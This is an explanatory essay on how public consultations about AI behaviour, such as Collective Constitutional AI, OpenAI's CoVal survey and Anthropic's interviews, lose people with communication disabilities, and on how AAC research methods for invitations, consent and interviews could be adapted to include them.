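# Including people with communication disabilities when the public is asked how AI should behave

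## Communication disability, participatory design and public input on AI

A communication disability is a lasting difficulty in speaking, in understanding or producing language, or both. Some people have one from birth, for example because of cerebral palsy. Others acquire one through a stroke, a head injury or a disease such as Parkinson's. Many people with communication disabilities rely on signs, gestures, picture boards or devices that turn typed text into speech. Specialists call these methods augmentative and alternative communication (AAC).

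Companies that build AI assistants have started asking members of the public how the assistants should behave. They mostly ask online, and answering usually requires reading, ranking and writing. Some people with communication disabilities cannot answer that way. Researchers who design communication aids together with the people who use them have found other ways to ask questions. It is an open question whether those methods would still work for asking how an AI system used by millions of people should behave.

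### Speech, language, movement and thought

The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), the professional body for speech and language therapists in the United States, distinguishes speech disorders from language disorders, which laypeople often confuse. ASHA's *Definitions of Communication Disorders and Variations* (1992) defines a speech disorder as an impairment of articulation, fluency or voice, and a language disorder as impaired understanding or use of "spoken, written and/or other symbol systems". Replacing a spoken interview with a typed form may therefore solve the whole problem for someone with a speech impairment, but it may not help someone with a language impairment, who has the same difficulty with written language.

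A single stroke can cause both dysarthria, in which the speech muscles are weak, paralysed or poorly coordinated, and aphasia, a language impairment that follows brain damage. *NUVA*, a paper on software for aphasia therapy, gives an example of the difference. A person with dysarthria might choose the right word, "spoon", and pronounce it "poon", whereas a person with aphasia often knows what they want to say but cannot find the word.

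Limited movement in the hands or arms also makes it hard to use a keyboard or touchscreen, and cognitive difficulties with memory, attention or reasoning can make the question itself hard to follow. Four invented examples of people show how differently these difficulties combine.

A man with motor neurone disease, a progressive paralysis, can no longer speak or use his hands. He reads as well as he ever did and types by looking at letters on a screen. Answering a questionnaire takes him time and strength. Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026) report in *It's Complicated* that ordinary speech runs at over 150 words a minute, while text entry with a communication aid can be as slow as two. At that speed, a hundred-word answer takes fifty minutes. Eye tracking also requires constant attention, with few chances to rest, and users report fatigue and eye strain.

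A woman with aphasia after a stroke follows most of a conversation but produces only single words, and her writing is impaired too. *Treatment of aphasia in linguistically diverse populations* cites a National Aphasia Association estimate that over two million people in the United States have aphasia. Strangers may take her silence for a loss of intellect. *AI and Aphasia in the Digital Age* states that aphasia leaves intelligence intact, though some cognitive impairment can accompany it. *Different Cognitive Profiles of Patients with Severe Aphasia* cites a review of 47 studies, with 1,710 patients in all, in which about three in five studies found that people with aphasia after a stroke tended to score below healthy people on most nonverbal tests. A researcher who meets this woman therefore has to find out whether her reasoning is impaired, rather than assume either way.

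Some people with intellectual disabilities communicate by pointing to pictures on a board. *Using the ICF Framework to Assess Communicative Competence in Dyadic Communication* lists these boards among the aids that frequently benefit children and adolescents with intellectual and developmental disabilities in Taiwan. A person who uses one may not follow a long or abstract question, and can point only to the symbols on the board, which somebody else has usually chosen. If the board has no picture for "private", they cannot point to it, whatever they think about privacy. It is hard for others to tell how far the pictures understate the person's thinking. Creer, Enderby and Judge (2016), in *Prevalence of people who could benefit from augmentative and alternative communication (AAC)*, asked British specialists about people with learning disabilities (the British term for intellectual disabilities).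 The specialists thought that many communicate at about the level of their other abilities and that some think well beyond what they can express.

Some people with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities use no words, signs or pictures, and have no reliable way of indicating yes or no. *Machine learning-based classification of the movements of children* describes how they communicate through small movements, postures, sounds and muscle tension that have "no shared meaning" and that close caregivers read better than anyone else. Therapists call this non-symbolic communication. Reaching for a cup is another example, and *The spectrum of communication abilities in children with 12 rare neurodevelopmental disorders* points out that such behaviour leaves more of the interpreting to the other person. *Increased heart rate functions as a signal of acute distress*, a study of people with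 intellectual disability who were "essentially non-communicating", found that caregivers mostly agreed with one another about what a given behaviour meant, which suggests they were not simply guessing. But people who know each other can agree on a wrong reading, and the behaviours in the study concerned likes, dislikes, pain and pleasure, which are very different from a view about what an AI system should refuse to do.

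### AAC and the people it could help

ASHA's *Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC)* divides AAC into unaided and aided forms. Unaided AAC uses only the body, as in manual signs, gestures and facial expressions, while aided AAC requires an object. Low-tech aids include picture boards, letter boards, photographs, and pen and paper. High-tech aids are electronic and range from a button that plays one recorded message to a tablet or dedicated speech-generating device on which the user builds sentences from letters or symbols. Users who cannot touch a screen can select items by eye gaze, by pointing with the head, or by scanning, in which the device steps through the options until the user stops it with a switch.

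Most people mix these, and many also speak. Frisch, Peters and Vertanen (2025), in *The Role of AAC in Social Communication and Community Engagement*, ran a written online discussion with five autistic adults, four of whom used speech. Some participants described shutdowns, periods of overload in which speaking becomes very hard or impossible. A recruiter who screens by asking "Can you speak?" would misclassify such people, because their ability to speak varies from day to day.

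The number of people who might benefit from AAC is uncertain. The most widely circulated figures come from ASHA, which cites the AAC textbook authors Beukelman and Light in saying that about 5 million Americans and 97 million people worldwide may benefit from AAC. The white paper *Priorities for Future AAC Research and Development* (2025) uses the same numbers for people who cannot rely on speech alone to be heard and understood, but these may not be the same group.

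Creer and colleagues estimated that 536 people per 100,000 in the United Kingdom, or about 0.5% of the population, could benefit from AAC. They listed the medical conditions that lead people to need AAC and searched the literature for how common each one is. They then worked out what share of people with each condition have speech, language or communication needs, and asked four to six specialist therapists per condition what share could benefit from AAC. Nine conditions account for 97.8% of the total. The largest groups are people with dementia (123 per 100,000), Parkinson's disease (120), autism (100), learning disabilities (70.5) and stroke (61.4), so many of those who could benefit are probably old and have a progressive illness.

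The estimate is imprecise because its last step relies on a few experts' judgement, people with two conditions may be counted twice, and the rarest conditions are missing. It is still useful as an order of magnitude. A panel of a thousand people that mirrored the British population would include about five who could benefit from AAC. It would include around 35 with some speech, language or communication need linked to the listed conditions, based on Creer and colleagues' estimate of 3,464 per 100,000. Very few people in either group would own an electronic aid, so looking for devices would miss most people with communication disabilities. A survey of British service providers, cited by ASHA, found that they knew of powered aids in use by an average of 0.0155% of people, roughly one for every 35 who could benefit from some form of AAC.

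### Participatory design

Participatory design means designing a tool together with the people who will use it. Frisch and Vertanen (2025), in *Refining Participatory Design for AAC Users*, trace it to a movement for workplace democracy in 1970s Scandinavia, when computers were entering more and more jobs. The movement treated workers as having knowledge that designers lacked, and expected each side to learn from the other.

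Designers can involve users to very different degrees. They may watch people use a tool in its normal setting, or question them while they work. Co-design requires the most from users, who sketch, test and revise the tool with the designers. The usual forms of these methods work poorly for AAC users who communicate slowly and tire quickly, because they can say little in a one-hour interview. Designers have adapted the methods, for instance by spreading an interview over several sessions or letting people reply in writing over days.

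### Why AI developers ask the public

After a language model has learned from a huge body of text, its developer trains it further to behave as intended. In one common method, people compare the model's answers and the developer trains the model on their choices. This leaves the values involved implicit, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that a pool of raters that over-represents some groups can bias the result.

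Several developers now also write down how their systems should behave. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI constitution as a structured statement of the principles, values and limits that a system should follow, including which take priority when they conflict. In the original technique, Constitutional AI, the model first trains on answers revised against passages of the document. It then goes through reinforcement learning, where feedback on which answers are better is based on the constitution instead of human ratings. Using a document appeals to Beltoft and colleagues because people can read, cite and dispute it.

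The two best-known examples differ in their intended reader. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that the company Anthropic intends for its assistant, Claude. Anthropic describes the text as written primarily for Claude and uses it at several stages of training. The Model Spec (short for specification) of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a mainly human audience, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026): staff, users, developers, researchers and policymakers. The Model Spec combines hard rules, which no user can override, with defaults, which users can change.

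Somebody has to choose those rules and defaults, such as how readily an assistant should discuss suicide or voice an opinion on an election, and technical skill does not settle the choice. OpenAI concedes that many such matters have no single morally correct answer that everyone could accept. In *Collective alignment* (2025), an account of a survey of about a thousand people, the company says it asks the public because no one person or institution should decide for everybody. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) argues that laboratories that define truth and proper conduct for a global audience exercise "private, unaccountable sovereignty", and calls for regulation as well as wider participation.

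Consultation can also be narrower than a public survey. Anthropic sought comments from outside experts on its constitution, and its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions it has since held with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Such people are practised at putting values into words, but a public-input process, an organised collection of public views to inform a model's rules, is supposed to reach people without that practice.

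### The argument for adapted methods

The case for bringing the methods of AAC researchers into public-input processes on AI rests on five premises:

1. Public-input processes lose some people because of the form of the questions, and not because those people lack relevant views.
2. Adapted methods, such as pictures, extra time or yes/no questions, let some of them express those views.
3. The answers are comparable with other people's: they mean the same thing, and analysts can pool them.
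4. The answers are the person's own, and did not come from a helper or from predictive software.
5. The answers can affect the result.

Therefore, adapted methods can make the process inclusive.

The first premise fits the way AAC researchers already think. In *Dismantling societal barriers that limit people who need or use AAC*, Light, Fager and colleagues (2025) attribute much of what holds people back to policy, practice, technology, attitudes, and other people's lack of knowledge and skill. *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025), a study of disability inclusion in organisations that build AI products, shows how the loss can happen without ill will. A team found unintelligible recordings in its speech data, and a coworker said they most likely came from users with speech disabilities. The team could not confirm this, had no plan for such data, and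 left the recordings out. Because this was product data and not a consultation, the example does not show that public-input processes work the same way.

The conclusion depends on what "inclusive" means, and the word has at least three senses. A process may be inclusive because people with communication disabilities can take part, because the results adequately represent them, or because they can influence the outcome.

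Taking part is the easiest to secure. If the first two premises hold, the man who types by eye gaze can take part if he has enough time, and the woman with aphasia probably can with the right materials. Representation also needs the third and fourth premises, since answers that mean something different, or that a helper supplied, do not represent the person. It requires enough participants too, which none of the five premises guarantees. Even if five people in a panel of a thousand all answer perfectly, their answers are very limited evidence about a group that includes people with conditions as different as dementia and cerebral palsy. The woman with no reliable yes or no seems unable to take part in this sense, and any representation would have to come through a proxy who answers in her place.

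The fifth premise concerns influence, and here communication is only part of the difficulty. Beltoft and colleagues use a ladder of participation published in 1969 by Sherry Arnstein, a writer on the subject. On the bottom rungs, the authorities stage participation to approve decisions they have already made. On the middle rungs, they inform and consult people without any duty to act on the replies, which Arnstein called tokenism. On the top rungs, citizens hold real power through partnership, delegation or control. A developer could translate every question into pictures and stay on the same rung. But if a process doesn't bind the developer to anything, the other participants have no power either, so the fair comparison is whether an answer given through a picture board has the same chance of changing a rule as a typed answer from another participant.

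## Where current public-input processes on AI lose people

When developers consult the public, they do not usually count people with communication disabilities, so nobody knows how many take part or how many give up halfway. Where they drop out has to be inferred from the procedures, which several developers have described in some detail. The organisers first have to find a person and let them past any screening questions. The person then has to understand the task and produce an answer. Finally, analysts clean the data and discard any answers they cannot use.

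### Finding and screening participants

The first large experiment of this kind took place in 2023, when Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot and then trained a model on the result. The models of that time are long out of date, but the designers recorded their decisions in unusual detail. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that they recruited 1,002 adults through a survey company and matched them to the US population on age, gender, income and geography. They could use only the categories the company tracked, which did not include race, and they did not match participants on disability either.

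Candidates first answered two multiple-choice questions, one about the topics they had discussed with friends or family in the past month and one about the news articles they had read in the past four months. Only those who selected generative AI both times could continue. Huang and colleagues added this screen because pilot runs without it had attracted more spam. They assumed it would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had already heard of ChatGPT.

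That may be right for the population as a whole, but the screen selects people by how much they talk and read, which a communication disability reduces. The man with motor neurone disease, who types by eye gaze at perhaps two words a minute, probably uses few of them to chat about generative AI. The woman with aphasia may have stopped reading newspapers. Either could have used a chatbot and formed a view of it, and still have failed the screen.

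OpenAI recruited participants for its 2025 survey in 19 countries. They had to read English but could write their reasons in their native language. OpenAI acknowledges that the reading requirement biased the selection, presumably with speakers of other languages in mind. It can also exclude a woman who has spoken English all her life but has read it poorly since her stroke. Letting her write in her native language doesn't help, because her aphasia affects that language.

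During one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account on its Claude website to be interviewed for *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026). A version of Claude interviewed 80,508 people in 70 languages. Anthropic notes that these were active users who had already found enough value in AI to keep using it. A person who finds a text chatbot unusable because of a language impairment is unlikely to have an account, and so probably never saw the invitation. Anthropic had earlier tested this AI interviewer on 1,250 professionals, a group that excludes anyone who has had to stop working for good because of a stroke or illness.

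Anthropic's next project was meant to reach people who do not use AI. *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an online survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, drawn from the panel of the polling company YouGov. The pollsters set quotas for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity within each state, and weighted the answers on the same characteristics. Again, there was no quota for disability. Yet when respondents picked their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, 36% included helping people with disabilities, second only to curing diseases.

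Weighting cannot make up for the missing quota. Analysts can correct for a shortage of young men by counting each young man's answers more heavily, but if people with aphasia are missing, weighting counts the answers of others of their age and education more heavily, and most of those people have no aphasia. The survey is large enough that a single extra question about communication disability would have told Anthropic a good deal. If Creer and colleagues' British estimate held in the United States and the panel reached people in proportion, about 280 respondents could have benefited from AAC, more than the 232 in Alaska's sample, which Anthropic reports separately. By the same reasoning, around 1,800 respondents would have had some speech, language or communication need.

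Volunteer online survey panels almost certainly underrepresent people with communication disabilities. Many of those who could benefit from augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) are probably old and ill, and might be absent from an online panel even if every question were easy to answer.

### Reading the task

Participants in Collective Constitutional AI read short statements and voted "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on each. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants added the rest. Some were plain, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Another was that the AI should "actively address and rectify historical injustices and systemic biases" in its algorithms, which is difficult even for many people without a language impairment. Negative statements can also cause mistakes, such as one that the AI should not act as if it were giving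 official professional advice. Someone who wants a chatbot to talk like a doctor has to disagree with that statement, but if they miss the "not", they will agree with it by mistake.

OpenAI's participants had far more to read. For each prompt (a request from an imaginary user), they ranked four candidate replies by preference. Each person did this for 5 to 20 prompts, which means 20 to 80 replies. If each reply were 150 words long, 80 replies would come to 12,000 words. Participants also had to compare the four replies, which form six pairs, and a person who cannot remember the first reply while reading the fourth has to keep going back. The researchers had generated the replies to represent different realistic opinions about the best answer, so the differences that mattered might be in tone or emphasis.

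The same participants then rated criteria for a good reply. In *CoVal*, the dataset OpenAI released from this work, each person saw six criteria per prompt and rated each from −10 to 10, using positive numbers for things the model should do and negative numbers for things it should avoid (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). Across 20 prompts, that makes 120 ratings. For the man with motor neurone disease, this is tiring but possible, since he reads well and choosing a number takes few movements. Many people with aphasia would struggle with the wording of the criteria. One criterion, for a question about universal basic income, was that the model should "bolster its claims with concrete data".

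Some newer processes explain the subject before asking about it. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) ran a forum with Meta in November 2025 for 319 Americans on AI wearables such as smart glasses. Participants received written briefing materials and saw video versions during the event. They could also question a chatbot beforehand that answered only from those materials, and 56.5% did. The organisers did not design this for people with communication disabilities, but a person who reads slowly can replay a video or ask the chatbot again, which a page of competing chatbot replies does not allow. The materials were still policy proposals with arguments for and against, in ordinary English.

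### The time an answer takes

Voting takes the least effort of the ways to answer. In Collective Constitutional AI, participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if fewer were available, before adding their own. Huang and colleagues introduced this rule to reduce duplicates and nonsense. A man who selects by eye gaze could cast 30 votes, at one selection each, with rests. He could then write an eleven-word principle, such as "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible", in five and a half minutes.

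Huang and colleagues suggest that their method is a step towards a fair process because "every participant has an equal ability to express their views and vote". This is nearly true of him for voting. The woman with aphasia could press the buttons as easily as anyone and might understand some of the statements, but the box for adding a new statement would be of little use to her.

OpenAI wanted people to explain their rankings in writing, which can take hours for someone who writes slowly. If each reason is 40 words long, a person writing two words a minute would need 20 minutes for one reason, 100 minutes for the minimum of five prompts, and six hours and 40 minutes for twenty. Reading, ranking and rating would take additional time. The estimate depends heavily on the person, since someone who types ten words a minute would need 80 minutes for the twenty reasons.

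He could write only five words per reason, which would take two and a half minutes each, or 50 minutes for twenty. But he would then give OpenAI a ranking with almost no explanation. In one of OpenAI's two methods for turning answers into proposed rules, a researcher reviewed the responses and drafted a change. An AI model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported the change, contradicted it or did not mention it, so a ranking without a reason would add nothing to that check.

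Participants could choose to write their own criteria, and those who did gained some influence over the scores. Hitzig and colleagues score a model's reply by adding up the weights of the criteria it satisfies. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Participants never saw criteria written by others, so each of these was rated only by its author. A written criterion that its author rated 10 has a weight of 10 × 1 = 10. A ready-made criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average has the same weight, 5 × 2 = 10. One person who writes a criterion can therefore have as much influence as 16 people who only rate one moderately. This applies to the full version of the dataset, while a shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria for each prompt and counts them equally.

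An interview by an AI system poses a different problem, because the interviewer keeps asking for more. One participant in Anthropic's interviews published the whole exchange in a blog post, *anthropic research subject #80,508*. The interviewer said the conversation would take 10 to 15 minutes. It followed most answers with a request to say more, for instance about what a metaphor meant or how a piece of work had gone. The participant's 13 answers came to roughly a thousand words. Someone who writes two words a minute would need more than eight hours to write that much.

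This participant was talkative, and a terse one could finish much sooner. But the order of the questions matters for people who tire. Anthropic's interviewer asked about hopes first and concerns later, and Anthropic says it filtered out people who did not answer the question about concerns. The talkative participant had written about 300 words before reaching that question. The man with motor neurone disease would have needed two and a half hours to write that much, and if he had stopped to rest and not come back, the analysts might have treated him like somebody who had lost interest. In Anthropic's Public Record survey, by contrast, people who skipped a question or answered "don't know" generally stayed in the percentages.

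Fixed session lengths make participation even harder for people who type slowly. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, a continuing series of online consultations, recruits people through the research platform Prolific for sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. Someone who types two words a minute could write only 30 to 120 words in that time, even if they typed for the entire session.

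Live video discussion leaves the least room for people who need more time to compose what they say. The forum on wearables used Stanford's *Online Deliberation Platform*, which has timed agendas and aims to give everyone a better chance to speak. An automated moderator managed a queue of speakers, nudged people who had not spoken and moved the group through the agenda. In a one-minute turn, a man composing on an eye-gaze device gets through two words. He could prepare some remarks from the briefing materials and play them on his turn, but he could not answer what somebody had just said. Nudges help people who are shy, but not someone who has been typing since the discussion began.

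Organisers have kept using this format. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents on the same platform in November 2025, in a forum backed by Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, with another forum to follow in 2026. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) calls the participants a representative sample. Disability came up as a topic in the forum on wearables, where some participants who otherwise disliked glasses that start recording on their own thought the feature could help disabled people interpret their surroundings. The Stanford lab's demographic tables for that forum list gender, age, education and urban or rural residence, but do not show whether any disabled people took part.

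### Where text already works

Some evidence points towards inclusion. Anthropic quotes an office worker in Ukraine who wrote, "I am mute", and who had built a text-to-speech bot with Claude's help and could now talk with friends almost live. An American tradesperson with a learning disorder told the interviewer that "AI can read past" it. An interviewer that can follow misspelt or muddled text is easier to answer than a form that requires a tidy paragraph.

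So a typed interview removes the barrier for some people whom a telephone poll would have lost. But these two respondents already had an account and had accepted an invitation to chat, so their experience is no evidence about people who have trouble chatting in text. The published quotations also don't show how common participants like these two were. The interviewer asked people not to share health details, which is sensible for privacy but means the transcripts will mention a disability only when somebody ignores the request.

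### Speaking instead of typing

Anthropic's interviewer suggested voice dictation to people whose device offered it. A developer could go further and hold the interview aloud, which would help a person who speaks clearly but cannot use a keyboard. The woman with aphasia would also not have to spell, which may help her even if she produces only single words.

For people with dysarthria, the result depends on the speech recogniser. These systems are trained mostly on recordings of people with typical speech, and they make more errors on dysarthric speech, especially when the impairment is severe. Developers can reduce these errors by training on recordings of atypical speech or by adapting the system to one speaker, but a person who joins a public consultation for 15 minutes normally uses the general version. Leaving unintelligible recordings out of the speech data, as the product team described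 earlier did, is one way the general version stays bad at recognising dysarthric speech.

One transcription error can reverse the meaning of an answer about values. If the transcript omits "not", for example, "it should not tell my doctor" becomes "it should tell my doctor". An AI interviewer could read its transcript back and ask whether it was right, but this takes time and works best for people who can understand the sentence and say when it is wrong.

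Better speech recognition would not solve the problem for the woman with aphasia. The system may transcribe every sound correctly and still have only "doctor … no … the, the … home". It may also treat a long pause as the end of her answer and ask the next question while she is still looking for a word. Developers can make the system wait longer, and she might find it less embarrassing to talk to than an impatient stranger, but she would still be answering open questions with very few words. The man with motor neurone disease has a device that can speak his sentences in a clear synthetic voice, so a recogniser would probably understand him, but he would still take just as long to compose them.

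### What analysts discard

Moderators can still remove an answer after a person has given it. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI contributed 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderation. The moderators removed duplicates, hateful or irrelevant statements, "nonsense" and statements "too badly phrased to be understood". Duplicates may account for many of the losses. Where they could, the moderators rewrote a statement to save it. Encouragingly, they expanded "Never sexually harass", which has only three words and no subject, into a full sentence about what the AI should never do to users.

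Public-input processes can lose ambiguous answers when moderators only review them later. Suppose a person with a picture board points to the symbols for "computer", "secret" and "no". This could mean that the AI should not pass on secrets, or that it should not keep any from its user. Someone who was with the person could ask a follow-up question, but a moderator reading the answer in a spreadsheet afterwards has to guess or discard it.

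Hitzig and colleagues used language models to clean the criteria participants had written. They removed entries that failed to follow the instructions, such as "Yes", "+1" and "I like this". They also removed entries that were contradictory, too subjective, irrelevant to the prompt or unclear (their example of an unclear entry was "No resignation form updated"). About 15,000 criteria remained across 986 prompts.

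These rules make sense for the purpose, since "Yes" is useless as a criterion for judging a chatbot's reply, whoever wrote it. The researchers deliberately kept entries with spelling mistakes and clumsy wording if they could still use them. They also kept some short entries, such as "Give a factual reply only".

The entry "No resignation form updated" is a complete instruction. It resembles the way some people with aphasia speak and write, with the content words present and the grammar that connects them missing. This doesn't show that its author had aphasia, because a hurried participant or a bad translation could have produced the same four words. But a classifier receives only the words, so it cannot distinguish a careless entry from one that took somebody ten minutes to write.

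Such rules may discard the answers of people with aphasia more often than other answers. This is a plausible inference, but no published measurement appears to exist. A developer could fairly easily test it by asking people with aphasia a few of the same questions, confirming with each of them what they meant, and running the answers through the usual filters. If the filters removed many of these answers, that would confirm the loss, and if not, organisers could turn their attention to recruitment and reading.

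### How the barriers fall on the four people

The stages affect the four people described earlier very differently.

| | Finding and screening | Reading | Answering | Cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man with motor neurone disease | Might fail a question about recent conversations | Little difficulty | Can vote and rank; written reasons and interviews take hours | Low risk, unless he stops before the end |
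| Woman with aphasia | Might fail a reading requirement or a question about news | Long replies and abstract criteria are hard | Might vote or rank simple material; cannot write reasons | Fragments may look like careless entries |
| Picture-board user with an intellectual disability | Unlikely to be on a panel or hold an account | Most of the text is out of reach | The board may lack the symbols | Symbols without grammar are ambiguous |
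| Woman with no reliable yes or no | Nobody would normally invite her | No evidence that she could follow the question | No signal that a stranger can read | Nothing to clean |

The first premise is that people drop out because of the form of the questions. The man with motor neurone disease supports it most clearly, because he can answer the same questions in the same wording as everybody else if he has a week instead of an hour. The premise is plausible for the woman with aphasia, since much of what stops her is the amount and difficulty of the text, but only an adapted version could show how much she would have to say. It is harder to judge for the picture-board user, because simplifying the question enough may turn it into a different question, and some people in his position may have had too little contact with AI systems to hold a view about them. The premise fails for the woman with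 no reliable way to signal yes or no, because nobody knows of a form of question that she understands.

Stroke research has a longer history of the same problem. Researchers have often excluded people with aphasia from clinical trials because the consent forms and many of the outcome questionnaires rely on language. Doctors then apply the results to patients with aphasia anyway, much as a developer applies its rules to every user of a model. But trial researchers have a stronger reason for caution, because they must not expose people to medical risk without informed consent, and a survey about chatbots carries much less risk. Trial protocols also normally list their exclusion criteria, so a reviewer can count the trials that excluded people with aphasia and ask whether they had to. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's processes, a reading requirement, a news question, a text box and a filter exclude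 people with aphasia, although the organisers adopted each for some other purpose and never listed aphasia as an exclusion criterion.

Adapting the questions solves only part of this problem. Pictures and extra time help people read and answer, but they don't reach people who are on no survey panel or who fail a screening check before the first picture appears. They may also produce the kind of short answer that a filter removes. An organiser who adapted only the questions could easily get no answers from people with aphasia and wrongly conclude that the adaptation had failed.

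## How participatory design is adapted for people who use AAC

Researchers who run studies with AAC users adapt the invitation, the consent form, the wording of the questions, the length and place of the sessions, the ways participants may answer, and their own methods of recording the answers.

Few researchers have adapted participatory design for people who use AAC. In *Missing methods and epistemic injustice*, Keane and Kocsis (2025) found only 32 English-language studies that had involved AAC users in qualitative research, which mostly means interviews and group discussions. Three difficulties recurred in these studies: AAC users need more time, the people who help them communicate may also influence what they say, and a study's design can leave participants with little control. Keane and Kocsis blame the small number of studies on researchers and institutions that cannot or will not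 design and pay for suitable methods.

### An interview without adaptations

*The Challenges of Including Patients With Aphasia in Qualitative Research* (Prior, Miller and colleagues, 2020) describes interviews with stroke patients in Tasmania about their time in hospital. The researchers invited 117 patients, and 27 accepted. Five of the 27 had aphasia, but the researchers did not know this about four of them before the interview. They had planned an ordinary conversation with an audio recorder. The interviews with these five people lasted from 47 to 110 minutes, about as long as the others, so people who needed more time to speak did not get it.

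Interviewers and participants often found a way to communicate after a while. Participants nodded or clapped to confirm something, and squeezed the interviewer's hand when they wanted to speak. The audio recorder did not capture these signals, so after one interview a researcher wrote down as many of the man's gestures as possible from memory. Interviewers also caught themselves finishing people's sentences, and relatives often spoke for the participants. Prior and colleagues concluded that the technique did not suit people with aphasia. They recommend asking about communication beforehand and using video or a second interviewer. They also repeat earlier researchers' advice to cover less in each interview, lay material out clearly and use pictures, writing, gesture and mime.

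This evidence comes from five interviews and the researchers' own reflections, with no adapted interviews for comparison. Four participants' aphasia came as a surprise, so organisers of public-input processes who never ask about communication may already have respondents with aphasia without knowing it. Even in these poor interviews, the participants with aphasia spoke more often than the others about help with communication after a stroke and about involving the family.

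### Inviting people

*Making qualitative research accessible to people who have communication disability* (Molini Pennacchia, Bonyhady and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed guide to adapting research methods for people who use AAC. The team interviewed young AAC users about mental health, and its co-researchers included two people who need support to communicate and the mother of an AAC user. The evidence consists of excerpts in which a change of method visibly helped someone answer. The article does not say how many people took part or compare adapted interviews with ordinary ones.

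Their advertisement named kinds of AAC, including signing, eye gaze, communication books and nodding or shaking the head. Many people who communicate in these ways would not recognise themselves in a phrase such as "users of communication devices". The flyer used plain words, strong contrast and picture symbols. In a video, a co-researcher explained the project using her own AAC system. The team had learned that the word "interview" puts some AAC users off, so the advertisement said people could take part by email or text message.

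Walsh, Harman and colleagues (2024), in *Including People Who Use Augmentative and Alternative Communication in Qualitative Research*, recommended that study invitations say explicitly that people who use AAC are wanted. Their advisory group of AAC users with cerebral palsy said they assume a study does not want them unless the invitation says it does. This evidence is self-reported and does not compare response rates, but an organiser can follow the advice by adding only a sentence or two to an invitation.

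Both teams also send invitations through parents, therapists and disability organisations, because many AAC users have little presence online. However, these go-betweens can decide not to pass the invitation on. Walsh and colleagues mention a disability service that withheld information about a study because it assumed its AAC users were ineligible, incapable or not interested. An organiser should therefore use several routes at once. The picture-board user with an intellectual disability would probably hear about a consultation only from someone who supports him.

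### Consent and the dispute over quizzes

To give informed consent, a person has to understand what a study involves and agree to take part. Researchers usually hand out a long document, which a person with aphasia may not be able to read. In *Complex and alternate consent pathways in clinical trials*, Russell, Shepherd and colleagues (2023) suggest short, active sentences and written keywords for people with aphasia. They also report that researchers have used accessible consent materials, with pictures or video, in stroke trials.

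Molini Pennacchia and colleagues offered two ways to consent. People who read well could sign an ordinary form, which would suit the man with motor neurone disease. The others met the interviewer on a video call before the interview. The interviewer explained the study with pictures, through the person's own AAC system or with a supporter's help, and then asked three sets of questions:

1. How do you show "yes", "no", "unsure", "I want to stop or need a break" and "I am upset"?
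2. Do you agree to each main part of the study, such as the video recording?
3. How do you feel about taking part?

The first question asked participants for their consent, and they could answer with words, a nod, a device or the chat window. In most cases, a parent or guardian also consented. The interviewer relied on the participant's same signals for the rest of the interview. One woman had no reliable way to indicate yes or no, so she could not get past the first question.

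Some earlier researchers had also tested whether AAC users understood what they were agreeing to, for instance by asking them whether their real names would appear in a publication and whether they could withdraw without a penalty. Molini Pennacchia and colleagues considered doing the same, but dropped the idea after their co-researchers objected that nobody normally quizzes non-disabled people before letting them into a study. They cite a proposal that tests of capacity to consent should be stricter for riskier and more complicated studies.

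A quiz can still be useful because some people tend to say yes to any question, which researchers call acquiescence, and will also say yes to taking part. A quiz can reveal this tendency if the correct answer is sometimes "no". However, researchers routinely accept signatures from non-disabled people who haven't read the consent form, and those signatures are no better evidence of informed consent than an automatic yes.

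A survey about chatbots carries little risk, so a long test of understanding would be excessive. Participants probably most need to understand what happens to their answers, since OpenAI, for example, released a dataset from its survey. An organiser could ask every participant, disabled or not, one or two questions about this, which would meet the objection that testing only disabled people treats them unequally.

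Interviewers check consent throughout the interview because many AAC users find it hard to raise a new topic, such as wanting to leave. Molini Pennacchia and colleagues' interviewer therefore offered frequent chances to stop. When one participant answered a question with "want go", the interviewer asked whether they wanted a break, and they said no. The interviewer then asked whether they wanted to stop completely and, after a pause with no answer, asked again in simpler words. The participant said yes, and the interview ended. The earlier no suggests that the participant was not simply agreeing with everything.

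AAC users changed how the study worked by objecting to the quiz, but they rarely get the chance to do this. *Directions for inclusive AAC research* reviews 57 studies of adults with cerebral palsy who use AAC. An AAC user helped to plan, run, analyse or publicise the research in only seven of them. Williams and Zimmerman (2025), in *Nothing about AAC users without AAC users*, call for AAC users to lead research and warn that their involvement can become a token gesture.

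### Choosing how and when to answer

Researchers sometimes avoid the communication problem by asking a parent or carer instead of the person who uses AAC. Beneteau (2020), in *Who Are You Asking?*, argues for treating AAC users as the main participants and proposes a framework for choosing a method that suits each person. Beneteau's dissertation, *The Lived Experiences of Adults who Acquired Motor, Mobility, and/or Communication Disabilities* (2024), illustrates the range of methods with interviews from Beneteau's own research: one through conferencing software, one with a user of a high-tech device, one with a go-between whom the participant had chosen, and one with a participant who used no equipment.

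Molini Pennacchia and colleagues let participants take part in person, by video call, by text message or by email. Participants could combine these or switch if one was not working. The researchers had written this flexibility into the study plan, but they did not allow a parent to take over and answer everything.

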